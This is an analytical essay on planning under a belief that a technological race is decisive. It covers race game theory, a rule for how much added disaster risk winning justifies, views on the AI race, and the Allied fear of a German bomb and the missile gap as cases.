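# Planning and judgement when a technological race is believed to be decisive

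## What it means to believe a race is decisive

Governments, companies and research teams sometimes come to believe that whoever builds a new technology first will gain an advantage the others can never overcome. American leaders thought so about the atomic bomb and later about long-range missiles, and many officials and company heads now think so about artificial intelligence (AI). Those who believe this spend more, test less, commit to a design earlier and find it harder to stop. Whether that is sensible depends on facts about the rival and the technology that are often hard to find out.

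The director of a government laboratory expects to finish a powerful new system in 18 months, and intelligence officers estimate that a rival country's laboratory will finish in 20. An engineer asks for a four-month test that would catch a particular fault that could be catastrophic. Skipping the test would let the laboratory finish first without knowing whether the fault is there, while running it would delay the finish to month 22, two months after the rival. The director has to weigh the risk of the fault along with how reliable the 20-month estimate is, how bad it would be to come second, and whether the rival's engineers are asking for a test of their own.

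A race is a contest in which two or more actors pursue the same technology and gain by arriving first. The lead is how far one competitor is ahead of the next, in time or capability (two months, in the director's case). The prize is how much more the winner gains by coming first than it would have gained by coming second, and it can be far smaller than the value of the technology. A vaccine may be worth billions, but the prize for developing it first may be very small if the runner-up can copy it a month later.

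A race is decisive when its winner gains a large advantage that the losers cannot undo. Conviction is the probability an actor gives to its race being decisive, though people often treat that probability as certainty. A disaster is a failure of the technology that destroys the value of winning, often for every competitor. The hazard is the risk of disaster per month or year, given that none has happened yet.

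A robust plan still gives an acceptable result when its main assumptions turn out wrong. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes such a plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most cognitive tasks about as well as capable people. It recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare counters to AI-enabled weapons, whatever course the technology takes. The strategy aims neither to win the race nor to slow it, so it does not fail if someone has misjudged the race.

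### Three beliefs inside "we must win"

"We must win" combines three claims: that a rival is really racing, that arriving first settles something lasting, and that speeding up one's own side changes who arrives first. Any one of these can be true while the others are false.

A rival can be competing hard even when winning would bring no permanent advantage. The United States had the atomic bomb first, and the Soviet Union had its own four years later. It is also possible that winning would bring a lasting advantage but the rival is barely competing, as when American officials feared a "missile gap" that turned out not to exist. And a team may be right that it could overtake a slow competitor by working weekends, even in a market where the order of arrival doesn't determine who succeeds.

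The claim about one's own speed gets the least attention. Suppose the director drops the four-month test, and the rival's director hears of it and does the same. Both laboratories finish four months sooner, the gap between them stays the same, and both now have an untested system. Extra speed also helps little when an actor is too far ahead to be caught or too far behind to catch anyone.

Mateusz, who worked on the question at the research group Convergence Analysis, similarly separates four theses about AI: it is possible to build AI that would let a superpower dominate the world; it would be good for the United States to have such AI; the United States can build it soon enough to justify the investment; and trying to build it is still the best option once rivals react. Advocates of racing usually defend the last thesis and assume the other three.

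Believing that a rival is racing can also lead the rival to race. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that China does not appear determined to race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), but may feel compelled to if the idea of a race takes hold. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a volume by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Karl Mueller argues that even if a disarming first strike with AI is a technical fantasy, fear that a rival is close to being capable of one could provoke an attack. Because even a mistaken belief can have such consequences, there is good reason to study the belief separately from the facts.

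### Two games that are easy to confuse

A best response is the choice that is best for an actor given what the other side does. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices in which each side is making its best response, so neither can gain by changing its choice alone. Both sides can still dislike the equilibrium they are in.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to race, even though both would prefer mutual restraint. In a stag hunt, each side prefers restraint if the other is restrained, and racing only if the other races. The name comes from two hunters who can bring down a stag together but will each go after a rabbit if either doubts the other. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria in this game, and doubt keeps the sides from restraint, the better one. Some writers call this a trust dilemma.

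In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) give an exact condition that determines which game two countries are playing. Each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. One country builds AGI first and gets a payoff of A, and the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country still comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both payoffs fall by c, which represents the added risk of catastrophe.

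Now suppose the rival keeps to the baseline. Accelerating raises a country's chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x, so it gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and pays c. If the gain exceeds c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma; if c is larger, it is a stag hunt. For illustration, let A be 100, B be 20 and x be 0.3, so that the gain is 0.2 × 80 = 16. A country's expected payoffs are then:

| Own pace, rival's pace | If the cost is 10 | If the cost is 25 |
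|---|---|---|
| Baseline, baseline | 60 | 60 |
| Accelerated, baseline | 66 | 51 |
| Baseline, accelerated | 34 | 19 |
| Accelerated, accelerated | 50 | 35 |

With a cost of 10, accelerating gives a country a better result than restraint, whether its rival is restrained (66 to 60) or accelerates (50 to 34). Both countries therefore accelerate and end up with 50 each, when mutual restraint would have given them 60. With a cost of 25, restraint is the better response to a restrained rival (60 to 51), but accelerating is still the better response to a rival that accelerates.

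The three beliefs map quite neatly onto this model. A − B is the prize, and 0.5 − x is how much one's own speed changes who arrives first. The model multiplies them, so if either is zero, there is no reason to accelerate, however large the other is. The rival's behaviour enters separately and changes the best choice only in the stag hunt.

The game assumes that a single accelerating country triggers the whole cost, so once the rival races, one's own racing adds no further danger. The result depends heavily on this assumption, and Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if two racers were more dangerous than one. In the example, a country facing a racing rival should hold back if its own acceleration would add more than 16 to the cost. The argument "they are racing, so we must" therefore needs a premise about how much danger a second racer adds, which people who make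 the argument seldom state.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, derives a similar threshold in a different way. It assigns a value of zero to mutual restraint, in which nobody builds superintelligence. Building it alone leads to a disaster valued at −D with probability q, and otherwise to a win valued at W. Building alone is therefore better than mutual restraint only if (1 − q)W is greater than qD, that is, if q is below W/(W + D). If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game becomes a stag hunt once the chance of disaster passes 10%. If disaster is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. The post responds to Hunter Ash, a commentator who had written that restraint could make sense only with a chance of doom "well north of 50%". The 50% figure follows if disaster is only as bad as winning is good. A reader replied that someone who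 counts the whole future as part of the prize might consider winning even better than disaster is bad, which would raise the threshold above 50%.

The models differ on how the fear of losing affects the race. In Abraham and colleagues' model, a worse second place (a lower B) strengthens the temptation to accelerate, because under mutual restraint somebody still wins and it may be the other side. In the post's model, a worse second place does not change which game is being played, because under mutual restraint nobody wins. An actor terrified of second place could therefore reasonably refuse an offer to "slow down together" but accept an offer to "stop together".

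Timing matters too. When players meet again and again with no known end, the threat of future punishment can keep them cooperating, but AGI arrives once and then the game is over. Abraham and colleagues add rounds, with a probability p that AGI does not arrive in any given round, and suppose that each country fixes its pace at the start. Restraint then holds if

(1 − p)/p × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F,

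where C is what a country earns per round while both are restrained and F what it earns by accelerating alone. In the example with a cost of 10, the bracket is 6. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, restraint has to pay only 0.67 more per round than accelerating does. At a 50% chance it has to pay 6 more. With a cost of 25 the bracket turns negative, and a near finish makes restraint easier to hold. A finish that looks close strengthens whichever incentive is already there.

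Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. They start from the assumptions that motivate racing, that superintelligence brings a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first, and argue that these same assumptions make the race so dangerous that cooperation is the better strategy. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also finds that risks that accumulate on the way to AGI could create conditions for cooperation. Cooperation would still be difficult, because even in a stag hunt each side needs some way to check that the other is restrained.

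### Who holds the belief about AI

*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2026) sorts expert opinion into dominance, extinction and replacement doctrines. Believers in dominance expect the first actor with superintelligence to be able to neutralise every opponent easily, mainly because they think AI will take over AI research, after which even a small lead will grow until nobody can close it. Believers in extinction largely agree about the pace but expect humanity to lose control of the result, a disaster that would leave the winner with no prize. Believers in replacement expect AI to do much of the work humans do now without overturning the economy or the balance between states, so they may see a race, but not a decisive one.

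The views of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, closely fit the dominance doctrine. He wrote in 2024 that "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind". That same year, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. According to Mateusz, the journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that the commission cited no evidence that the Chinese government meant to use AGI for a decisive advantage.

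President Trump expressed this belief simply when he told CNBC in July 2026 that "whoever's number one is going to really win the race," according to Prokerala's *Trump says US must win AI race* (2026). In September, a day after the head of the AI company Anthropic called for slower development, Trump told reporters in Ireland that "whoever wins AI wins," according to ChinaTechNews's *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). He added that winning would itself help with the risks, but did not say exactly what the winner would win.

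Anthropic's position is harder to place. In *2028* (2026), which sets out two scenarios for that year, the company urges the United States and its allies to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months over China, and it expects a lead in computing power to compound into a "durable lead in AI itself". That is close to the dominance doctrine. But Anthropic also warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line. In its bad scenario, the United States arrives first by a few months but gains no security advantage, because China adopts the technology faster. In Anthropic's view, then, arriving first is worth little without a large lead. It proposes tighter chip controls, a crackdown on the copying of American models, and exports of American AI. None of these proposals involves American laboratories building faster, and Anthropic fears that a neck-and-neck race would push them to skip safety measures.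 Anthropic also has a commercial interest in these controls, because it competes with the Chinese companies they would hold back.

Critics dispute different parts of the belief. Rendall and colleagues mostly doubt that there is a race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who finds the story of a Chinese dash for superintelligence "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They also note that the US government has repeatedly loosened its controls on advanced chips, which would be odd if it believed the race was decisive.

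The political scientist James Fearon, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that winning the race would be decisive between nuclear powers. A disarming first strike would have to work the first time, without a realistic test, against an opponent free to use decoys, randomise its movements and keep key systems off any network. Mateusz argues that being much stronger is often not enough, citing the American failures in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq. Fearon's argument seems better because he names the obstacles, whereas the United States held back much of its force in those wars. Mateusz also doubted, in early 2025, that AI would soon speed up its own development enough to matter. That doubt now seems weaker, since Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of this speed-up are arguably already visible in the work of AI coding agents.

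Both Fearon and Mateusz address something close to world domination, though, and a race can be decisive with a much smaller advantage. A country that could never safely invade its rival might still gain an economic lead that the rival could not reverse. Someone can therefore accept everything Fearon says about nuclear weapons and still hold a fairly high conviction that the race is decisive.

If the laboratory's director believes the race is decisive, several decisions follow. The first is how much risk of disaster to accept for the sake of winning. This depends partly on enmity, which measures how bad the rival's safe victory would be, from 0 (indifferent) to 1 (as bad as disaster). Next, the director should find out whether the 20-month estimate is reliable and whether second place would really be permanent, then decide how much money and effort to commit, and when. The director must then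 decide whether to give up the four-month test if the rival is giving up its own. Other decisions are whether to pursue one design or several in parallel in case some fail, and how much overlap to allow, meaning production or deployment that starts before testing ends. Urgency will affect the director's judgement throughout. Before it gets too strong, someone should write down the stopping conditions, which are the events that would oblige the project to slow, change course or end, and decide whether to adopt pacing, a deliberate limit on speed so that safety work can keep up.

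## Working out how much risk winning is worth

An actor must choose between a careful plan and a fast one, and its rival will behave the same way in either case. The fast plan makes the actor more likely to come first, but makes its technology less likely to work safely if the actor wins. A short formula gives the most extra risk the actor should accept.

The formula needs a common scale for the possible outcomes. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) counts an actor's own safe win as 1 and a disaster as 0, whoever causes it. A rival's safe win is worth 1 − e, where e is enmity. With an enmity of 0.2, a rival's safe win is 80% as good as one's own.

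### The rule

Let p be the actor's chance of winning under the careful plan, s the chance that its technology is safe if it wins, and r the chance that the rival's is safe if the rival wins. The careful plan is then worth, on average,

ps + (1 − p)r(1 − e).

The fast plan raises the chance of winning by Δp and lowers the actor's own safety by Δs, so it is worth

(p + Δp)(s − Δs) + (1 − p − Δp)r(1 − e).

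Subtracting the first from the second shows that speed pays when

Δp × [s − Δs − r(1 − e)] > p × Δs.

The bracket is the prize under the fast plan, and the left side multiplies it by the extra chance of winning. The right side is the cost of hurrying in the cases where the actor would have won anyway. Solving for Δs gives the largest acceptable added risk:

Δp × [s − r(1 − e)] / (p + Δp).

Suppose the actor has an even chance of winning, both sides' technologies are 90% safe, and hurrying adds 10 percentage points to the chance of winning. The most added risk the actor should accept is then 0.15 × e, where e is its enmity. That is 15 percentage points at an enmity of 1, 7.5 points at 0.5, and 3 points at 0.2.

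At an enmity of 1, an actor that takes on the full 15 points still has a 45% chance of a safe win, because it wins more often but also fails more often. The rival's chance of a safe win falls from 45% to 36%, and the overall chance of disaster rises from 10% to 19%. In effect, the actor has exchanged a nine-point chance of losing for a nine-point chance of disaster, which is an even trade only if it thinks the two are equally bad.

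The size of the stakes does not affect the limit. Disaster destroys the same future that winning would secure, so multiplying every value by a million multiplies both sides of the inequality by a million. What matters is how much difference speed makes. The table gives the largest acceptable added risk, in percentage points, for an actor that starts with an even chance:

| Enmity | Speed adds 10 points to the chance of winning | Speed adds 1 point | Speed adds 0.1 point |
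|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 1.8 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 0.88 | 0.09 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 0.35 | 0.04 |

If speed adds nothing to the chance of winning, the limit is zero.

The rule can also favour speed quite strongly. Suppose the laboratory director has a 30% chance of finishing first with the four-month test and a 70% chance without it. Even at an enmity of 0.2, the director should skip the test unless it would remove more than about 10 percentage points of risk. But if the estimate of the rival's progress is so uncertain that skipping the test raises the chance only from 45% to 55%, the limit falls to about 3 points.

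A team that is behind has more reason to take risks. At an enmity of 1, a team that could raise its chance of winning from 10% to 20% should accept up to 45 percentage points of added risk, while a team that could go from 80% to 90% should accept only 10. The leading team has more to lose, since it would probably have won anyway.

A careless rival can also justify speed. If the rival's technology is only 50% safe, the limit at an enmity of 0.2 rises from 3 points to 8.3. Even an actor with little enmity can therefore reasonably argue that "we have to win because we are more careful", though the argument weakens with every test the actor skips.

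Counting only the risk at launch can lead people to overestimate s. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) points out that if people have to keep control of powerful AI through successive stages, their chance of still having it falls exponentially with the number of stages. A 1% risk of failure at each stage gives a total risk of about 40% over 50 stages.

### The cost of rounding up to certainty

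The limit is proportional to enmity, so an actor that is unsure of its enmity can use the average, weighted by probability. Suppose it believes that a rival's victory would be as bad as disaster if the race is decisive (e = 1) but tolerable if it isn't (e = 0.2). In the example, its limit is then 3 points plus 12 times its conviction that the race is decisive. At 50% conviction it should accept 9 points of added risk, and at 90%, 13.8.

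An actor that sees even odds that the race is decisive, but plans as if that were certain, will accept up to 15 points of added risk instead of 9. By its own beliefs, a fast plan with 15 points of added risk is worth 0.594 and the careful plan is worth 0.63, so hurrying makes it worse off. Planning as if the race were not decisive is also a mistake, because the actor would then turn down a fast plan with 5 points of added risk, which is worth 0.654, more than the careful plan.

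It also matters whose enmity goes into the formula. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts observed in Time in 2023 that most people have little reason to care whether Meta beats Microsoft, while researchers and investors chasing fame and fortune may care a great deal. In the example, a company with an enmity of 0.5 would accept 7.5 points of added risk. If the public's enmity is 0.05, the public would accept less than one point, and it would suffer the disaster too.

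### When disaster is far worse than losing

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use a different scale. A country's own safe win is worth 1, a rival's safe win 1 − W, and a disaster −C, where C can be greater than 1. They present this as a departure from Armstrong and colleagues, because a disaster can now cost more than a win is worth. But adding C to every value and dividing by 1 + C brings back the original scale, with

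e = W / (1 + C).

If the winner takes everything (W = 1), a C of 1 means an enmity of 0.5, a C of 4 means 0.2 and a C of 99 means 0.01. An actor that hates its rival can still have a very low enmity if it thinks disaster would be far worse than defeat.

In this model, a country that wins by racing has a 15% risk of disaster, and one that wins after pausing to make its technology safe has none. Suppose two countries are equally capable, W is 1, and there is little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. By Roussel and colleagues' formulas, each country should pause if C is above 1.6 when its rival is pausing, but only if C is above 8.9 when its rival is racing. The second threshold is higher because a country that pauses while its rival races has an 18% chance of coming first and still faces the risk from the rival's technology. Pausing would be less attractive under the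 more realistic assumption that it leaves some risk.

The physicist Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, seems to have had extremely low enmity by this measure. Some of his colleagues worried in the early 1940s that an atomic explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. According to *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, in Nautilus, Compton later told the novelist Pearl Buck that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. Buck reported that Compton would have stopped the project if the risk had been above three in a million.

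Suppose building the bomb would have turned certain defeat into certain victory, and not building it carried no risk of disaster. The largest acceptable risk is then e. A limit of three in a million would mean Compton thought a Nazi victory was three-millionths as bad as the end of humanity, which is hard to believe unless he put enormous weight on future generations. He may never have worked it out this way. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, thinks Compton probably did give the figure, since he never corrected Buck's account. Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical work, called the story nonsense and said igniting the atmosphere was impossible.

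### When losing seems worse than disaster

Enmity can also be above 1, though Armstrong and colleagues leave this case out of their model. An actor with an enmity of 2 would accept 30 points of added risk in the example. It would hope for the rival's technology to fail, even if that meant a disaster for everyone. If it had almost no chance of winning otherwise, it would choose to win with a technology that was certain to fail rather than lose to one that worked.

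In *The Autobiography of Bertrand Russell*, Russell describes a dispute with the American philosopher Sidney Hook. By Russell's account, Hook thought Soviet rule over the world would be so dreadful that human extinction would be better. Russell replied that nobody knows the future, and that as long as people survive it may turn out far better than the past. He pointed out that only a generation separated the horrors of Genghis Khan from the admirable reign of Kublai Khan. He admitted that Hook could have found plenty of examples on the other side, and that his own case rested more on hope than on logic.

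*Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations* (McMahan, 1986) argues more fully that nuclear war would be worse than Soviet domination. Most people already living under Soviet domination found their lives worth living, and a war would kill them and everyone else who felt the same. For many people in poor or badly governed countries, Soviet domination might have been no worse than what they had. Above all, McMahan thinks it matters much more that future generations exist than that they are free of Soviet rule. He concludes that the United States should have preferred giving up nuclear weapons to its existing policy if doing so would have lowered the chance of war without raising the chance of Soviet domination by a much larger amount.

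Under the formula, for someone with an enmity of 0.2, one percentage point of added risk of disaster is as bad as five points of added risk of losing to a safe rival. McMahan's argument requires only that war be a little worse than domination, so even someone with a fairly high enmity could accept that premise. The harder premise to defend is that disarming would reduce the chance of war by nearly as much as it raised the chance of domination. McMahan concedes that this would be doubtful if deterrence had made war very unlikely.

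### Grace's Trojan horses

Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that people can race even when going fast isn't in their interest. She compares AI developers to cities hauling wooden horses through their own gates, each trying to get its horse inside before its enemies do. The horses might contain treasure or enemy soldiers, and a city can't find out which is in its own by watching its neighbours pull theirs. Grace separates being in a race from having good reason to go fast because people cite the race to justify putting others in danger and to dismiss agreements to slow down as hopeless. Both arguments assume that going fast is in the racers' interest.

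*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) tests that assumption with a simple game. Two players have ten units each. Building AI uses up one unit, and a player who builds alone takes everything the other has. But if anyone builds, there is some chance that both lose everything. If the rival is not building, building is worthwhile only when the chance of disaster is below 45%. If the rival is building, it is worthwhile up to 90%, because the first builder creates all the danger, as in Abraham and colleagues' model. In this game, the risk of disaster is therefore a much stronger reason not to start a race than not to join one.

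Grace's more detailed model makes a stronger case for staying out. Each player divides its effort between speed and safety, and half of one player's safety work also benefits the other. Unsafe AI has a 7% chance of causing disaster and another 7% chance of leaving the world with a permanently mediocre outcome. If the rival puts everything into speed, a player who does the same has a 50% chance of winning, while one who puts everything into safety is sure to lose. Grace finds that the player should still choose safety, because making the rival's AI safer is worth more than a 50% chance of winning with unsafe AI.

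Grace has shown that a selfish racer can do best by going slowly, but only if it would be fairly happy with a rival's victory. Enmity is low in Grace's example, where a rival's safe win is about 95% as good as one's own. If mediocre outcomes count as worthless and all others as successes, racing is worth about 0.84 and safety about 0.88. Racing becomes the better choice once enmity rises above about 0.14.

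A rival's unsafe AI would ruin everyone, as readers of *AI as a Trojan horse race* objected. The rule already allows for this by counting any disaster as 0, whoever causes it. It gives an actor a reason to win if its own technology is safer, but no reason to build a second AI that is just as dangerous as the rival's. There is also a middle course between racing as hard as possible and stopping the race for everyone, which another reader thought were the only rational choices. If going faster makes disaster more likely, an actor should stop speeding up at some point, even if the rival never slows down.

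### The fear of permanent tyranny

The best reply to Grace is that a rival's victory could lead to a tyranny that never ends. Hook (1962) feared this from a communist government with a monopoly on nuclear weapons, which could threaten to destroy any community that sheltered resistance fighters. Aschenbrenner fears it from superintelligence. 80eight's *What the future looks like with AI* quotes his warning that AI loyal to a dictator could examine every citizen for signs of dissent, and that robotic soldiers and police would never join a coup or rebellion. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has a similar fear about China. "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me," he wrote in an essay reported by Axios in *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

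This responds to Russell as well as Grace. Russell's hope depended on bad rulers eventually dying or falling from power, but AI might keep them in power and make their deaths irrelevant. The Soviet Union collapsed without a world war, which supports Russell, but it never had the monopoly that Hook feared. If Aschenbrenner is right, enmity could be close to 1, and caution would no longer be the better choice in Grace's example.

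Even so, an enmity of 1 justifies only 15 points of added risk in the earlier example, and much less if speed hardly changes who wins. Victory by one's own side could also lead to tyranny, since the winning government or company could use the same tools on its own people. If there is a 20% chance that one's own safe win would end in a tyranny as bad as disaster, an enmity of 0.5 towards the rival has the same effect as one of 0.375, and the acceptable added risk falls from 7.5 points to 5.6.

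*The Free World Must Prevail*, from Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, makes a different argument for speed, that democracies need a healthy lead to have a margin for error when superintelligence arrives. If an actor builds a lead without cutting safety and later uses it for testing, speed raises both p and s, so the rule allows it. But the actor does have to use the lead this way, which means slowing down when it is closest to winning.

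In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that supporters of racing underestimate the risks, overestimate the benefits to the winner and neglect the alternatives. The rule can correct the first two mistakes if the actor has better estimates, but it only compares the plans someone puts into it. A fast plan may beat a careful one and still be worse than making an agreement with the rival or spending more on safety without changing the pace.

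### Tiny chances of enormous stakes

Grace recounts a friend's argument that even if racing will probably end in death, there is still a little hope, and the whole future depends on who wins. Arguments like this can make a tiny chance outweigh everything else, so they could seem to justify almost anything. If the future could contain a trillion lives, a one-in-a-million chance of saving it is worth a million lives on average.

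Some philosophers accept this conclusion, known as fanaticism, and argue that it is hard to avoid. Most people would prefer a 99.9% chance of saving a hundred lives to the certainty of saving one. If we repeat that step ten thousand times, each time multiplying the chance by 0.999 and the number of lives by a hundred, the chance of saving anyone falls below one in 20,000, but the number of lives becomes astronomical. Someone who would rather save one life for certain than take this last gamble has to say which step was wrong, or deny that a series of improvements always leads to something better.

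One response is to put a ceiling on value, so that additional lives eventually count for almost nothing, but then someone near the ceiling would hardly care whether billions more people lived or died. A second is to treat very small probabilities as zero. But an actor can divide a serious risk into many small ones, each below the cutoff, and a one-in-ten-million risk taken a million times adds up to nearly 10%. A third is to distrust the numbers. People can invent enormous stakes much more easily than they can find evidence for them, so a claim that the whole future depends on one decision should start with a very low probability.

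Hurrying in a race may add a millionth to the chance of winning the future, but it may also add a millionth to the chance of destroying it. With an even chance of winning and an enmity of 1, an extra millionth of a chance of winning justifies at most 1.8 millionths of added risk of destruction. Nobody can estimate the safety of a new technology that precisely, so the calculation gives no reason to hurry. The philosophical positions on tiny probabilities don't change this much, because each treats the two chances in roughly the same way. An actor in this position would do better to base its decision on things it can measure, such as cost, and to prefer plans it can reverse.

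Enormous stakes change what counts as a small risk of disaster. Kent examined the safety case for a particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States, which some people feared might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. One group of physicists put the risk at less than one in 50 million over ten years and called this safe. Kent pointed out that a one in 50 million chance of killing everyone on Earth could still mean an average of 120 deaths. He calculated that a limit consistent with ordinary radiation rules would be about one in a million billion per year, even without counting future generations. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) suggests the rate of serious airline accidents, about one in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the risk from AI that could threaten humanity.

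These limits are far below the 3 to 15 points in the earlier example, and below the risks that some AI developers accept. If Anyone Builds It, in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, quotes Amodei's estimate of a 10% to 25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization", and notes that engineers aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance that a bridge will seriously fail in 50 years. The comparison is slightly unfair, because a rival might build a more dangerous AI if the developer waits, and bridge engineers don't face that problem. But only the rival justifies the difference, so if there is no rival, or if hurrying would not change who wins, an AI developer has no better excuse for a 10% risk than a bridge engineer would.

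## Checking whether there is a race and whether winning settles anything

An actor that is unsure whether its race is decisive can sometimes find out before it chooses a plan. Suppose, as before, that it has an even chance of winning and that both sides' technologies are 90% safe. A fast plan would raise its chance of winning to 60% but make its own technology only 80% safe. If the race is decisive and enmity is 1, the fast plan is worth 0.030 more than the careful one, on the scale where a safe win is 1 and disaster is 0. If the race isn't decisive and enmity is only 0.2, the fast plan is worth 0.042 less. The fast plan is therefore the better choice only if the actor is more than 58% confident that the race is decisive.

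### What an answer is worth

At 50% confidence that the race is decisive, the actor would choose the careful plan. If it could learn the truth first, it would switch to the fast plan whenever the race was decisive, gaining 0.030 half the time. Perfect information is therefore worth 0.015 to it. At 90% confidence, the actor would already choose the fast plan, and learning the truth would make it switch only one time in ten. Each switch would gain it 0.042, so perfect information is worth only 0.004.

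These values are easier to judge as delays. An actor that is 50% confident should accept a delay that lowers its chance of winning by up to 3 percentage points if checking would answer the question with certainty. At 90% confidence, it should accept a loss of only about half a point.

Real checks are sometimes wrong. To an actor who is 50% confident that the race is decisive, a report that is right 80% of the time, whether or not the race is decisive, is worth about 0.008, roughly half as much as perfect information. To an actor who is 90% confident, it is worth nothing. Even after a report that the race is not decisive, this actor would still be 69% confident that it is, and would still hurry. A source would have to be right about 87% of the time to change this actor's plan.

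Ignoring a fairly good source is reasonable if the 90% estimate is well founded. But suppose the evidence supports only 50%, and the actor is still 90% confident. It will value perfect information at 0.004, when the value based on the evidence is 0.021, because there is a 50% chance that its decision to hurry is a mistake. The most convinced actors will therefore see the least value in checking, even though they may need it most.

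### The German bomb

Two chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, in December 1938. Germany then stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over, as Albert Einstein told President Roosevelt in a letter in August 1939. The German army started a uranium project that year with some of the world's best physicists, including Werner Heisenberg. In 1941 a British committee concluded that a uranium bomb was feasible and might be ready in time to affect the war. The Allies had good reason to fear that Germany was ahead, but they knew very little about what its scientists were doing.

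In June 1942 Heisenberg and other physicists met Albert Speer, the German armaments minister. The Germans expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and they needed the materials and workers for other weapons. They kept a small reactor project but never made a serious attempt to build a bomb. The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build one, was just starting and spent most of its money after the German decision.

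The Allies took more than two years to find out whether they were in a race with Germany to build an atomic bomb. By early 1944 British intelligence officers doubted that Germany had a large programme. The best evidence that it did not came that November, when an American scientific intelligence mission called Alsos found a leading German physicist's papers in Strasbourg. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, kept investigating until Allied forces captured the German physicists and their uranium in the spring of 1945. The project continued throughout, and Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to resign on learning that there was no German bomb to deter.

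This error could persist without anyone having a budget to protect. German secrecy hid the decision, and Allied agents could not ask many questions about uranium without revealing why they wanted to know. Allied physicists also knew how much progress they had made and assumed that Heisenberg's group could do at least as well. Since missing a real German bomb might have lost the war, they treated silence from Germany as a reason to worry, although they would have heard the same silence if Germany had given up.

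### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Less than six weeks later it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American officials began to fear a "missile gap" in which Soviet ICBMs would greatly outnumber American ones and could destroy most American bombers before they took off.

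Parkinson and Potter, in *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history, compare the forecasts with what the Soviet Union built. The table gives the numbers of launchers from an intelligence estimate of February 1960, together with the Air Force's own figures and the true numbers, which analysts worked out later:

| Date | Actual launchers | Joint forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
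| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

When the agencies made this forecast, nobody had identified any Soviet launch site apart from the test range. The low end of the joint forecast was based on one factory making the missiles, and the high end on two. The analysts had seen the missile work in repeated flights and concluded that the Soviet Union would deploy it widely.

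There were signs that estimates of Soviet missile strength were too high. In 1959 a panel of outside experts noted that the Soviet Union had carried out 25 ICBM tests, fewer than the 30 to 40 it had expected by then. It judged the programme's pace "deliberate", but still thought the programme might produce as many as 400 to 500 missiles. Roland Inlow, who ran the CIA's missile branch, worked out that a force of about 500 would need many factories and perhaps as many as 500,000 construction workers, but nobody could find them. In early 1960 a working group reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only the test range.

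Soviet secrecy made the lack of evidence easy to dismiss. American U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the country, so the missiles could be somewhere else. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* (Bird and Bird) describes this as the problem of proving a negative, since one photograph can show that a missile site exists, but showing that there are hardly any requires photographs of every likely place. President Eisenhower also stopped the U-2 flights for 16 months during the controversy, partly because of Soviet protests and hopes for arms control. The flights ended for good in May 1960, when Soviet forces shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph two suspected ICBM sites.

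Soviet leaders encouraged the mistake. In February 1959 Nikita Khrushchev said his country had "organized the mass production" of ICBMs, and a CIA paper accepted this as fact a few months later. A rival that wants to deter an attack has a reason to look stronger than it is, so its boasts are poor evidence that it is racing.

Officials and senators also disagreed about what the forecasts should measure. In January 1960 the defence secretary, Thomas Gates, told Congress that there was no gap, because the agencies now estimated what the Soviet Union intended to build instead of what it could build. Senators suspected that officials had changed the measure to get a more comfortable answer. A worst-case estimate is useful for deciding what defences to buy, but it misleads people who read it as a prediction of what the rival will do.

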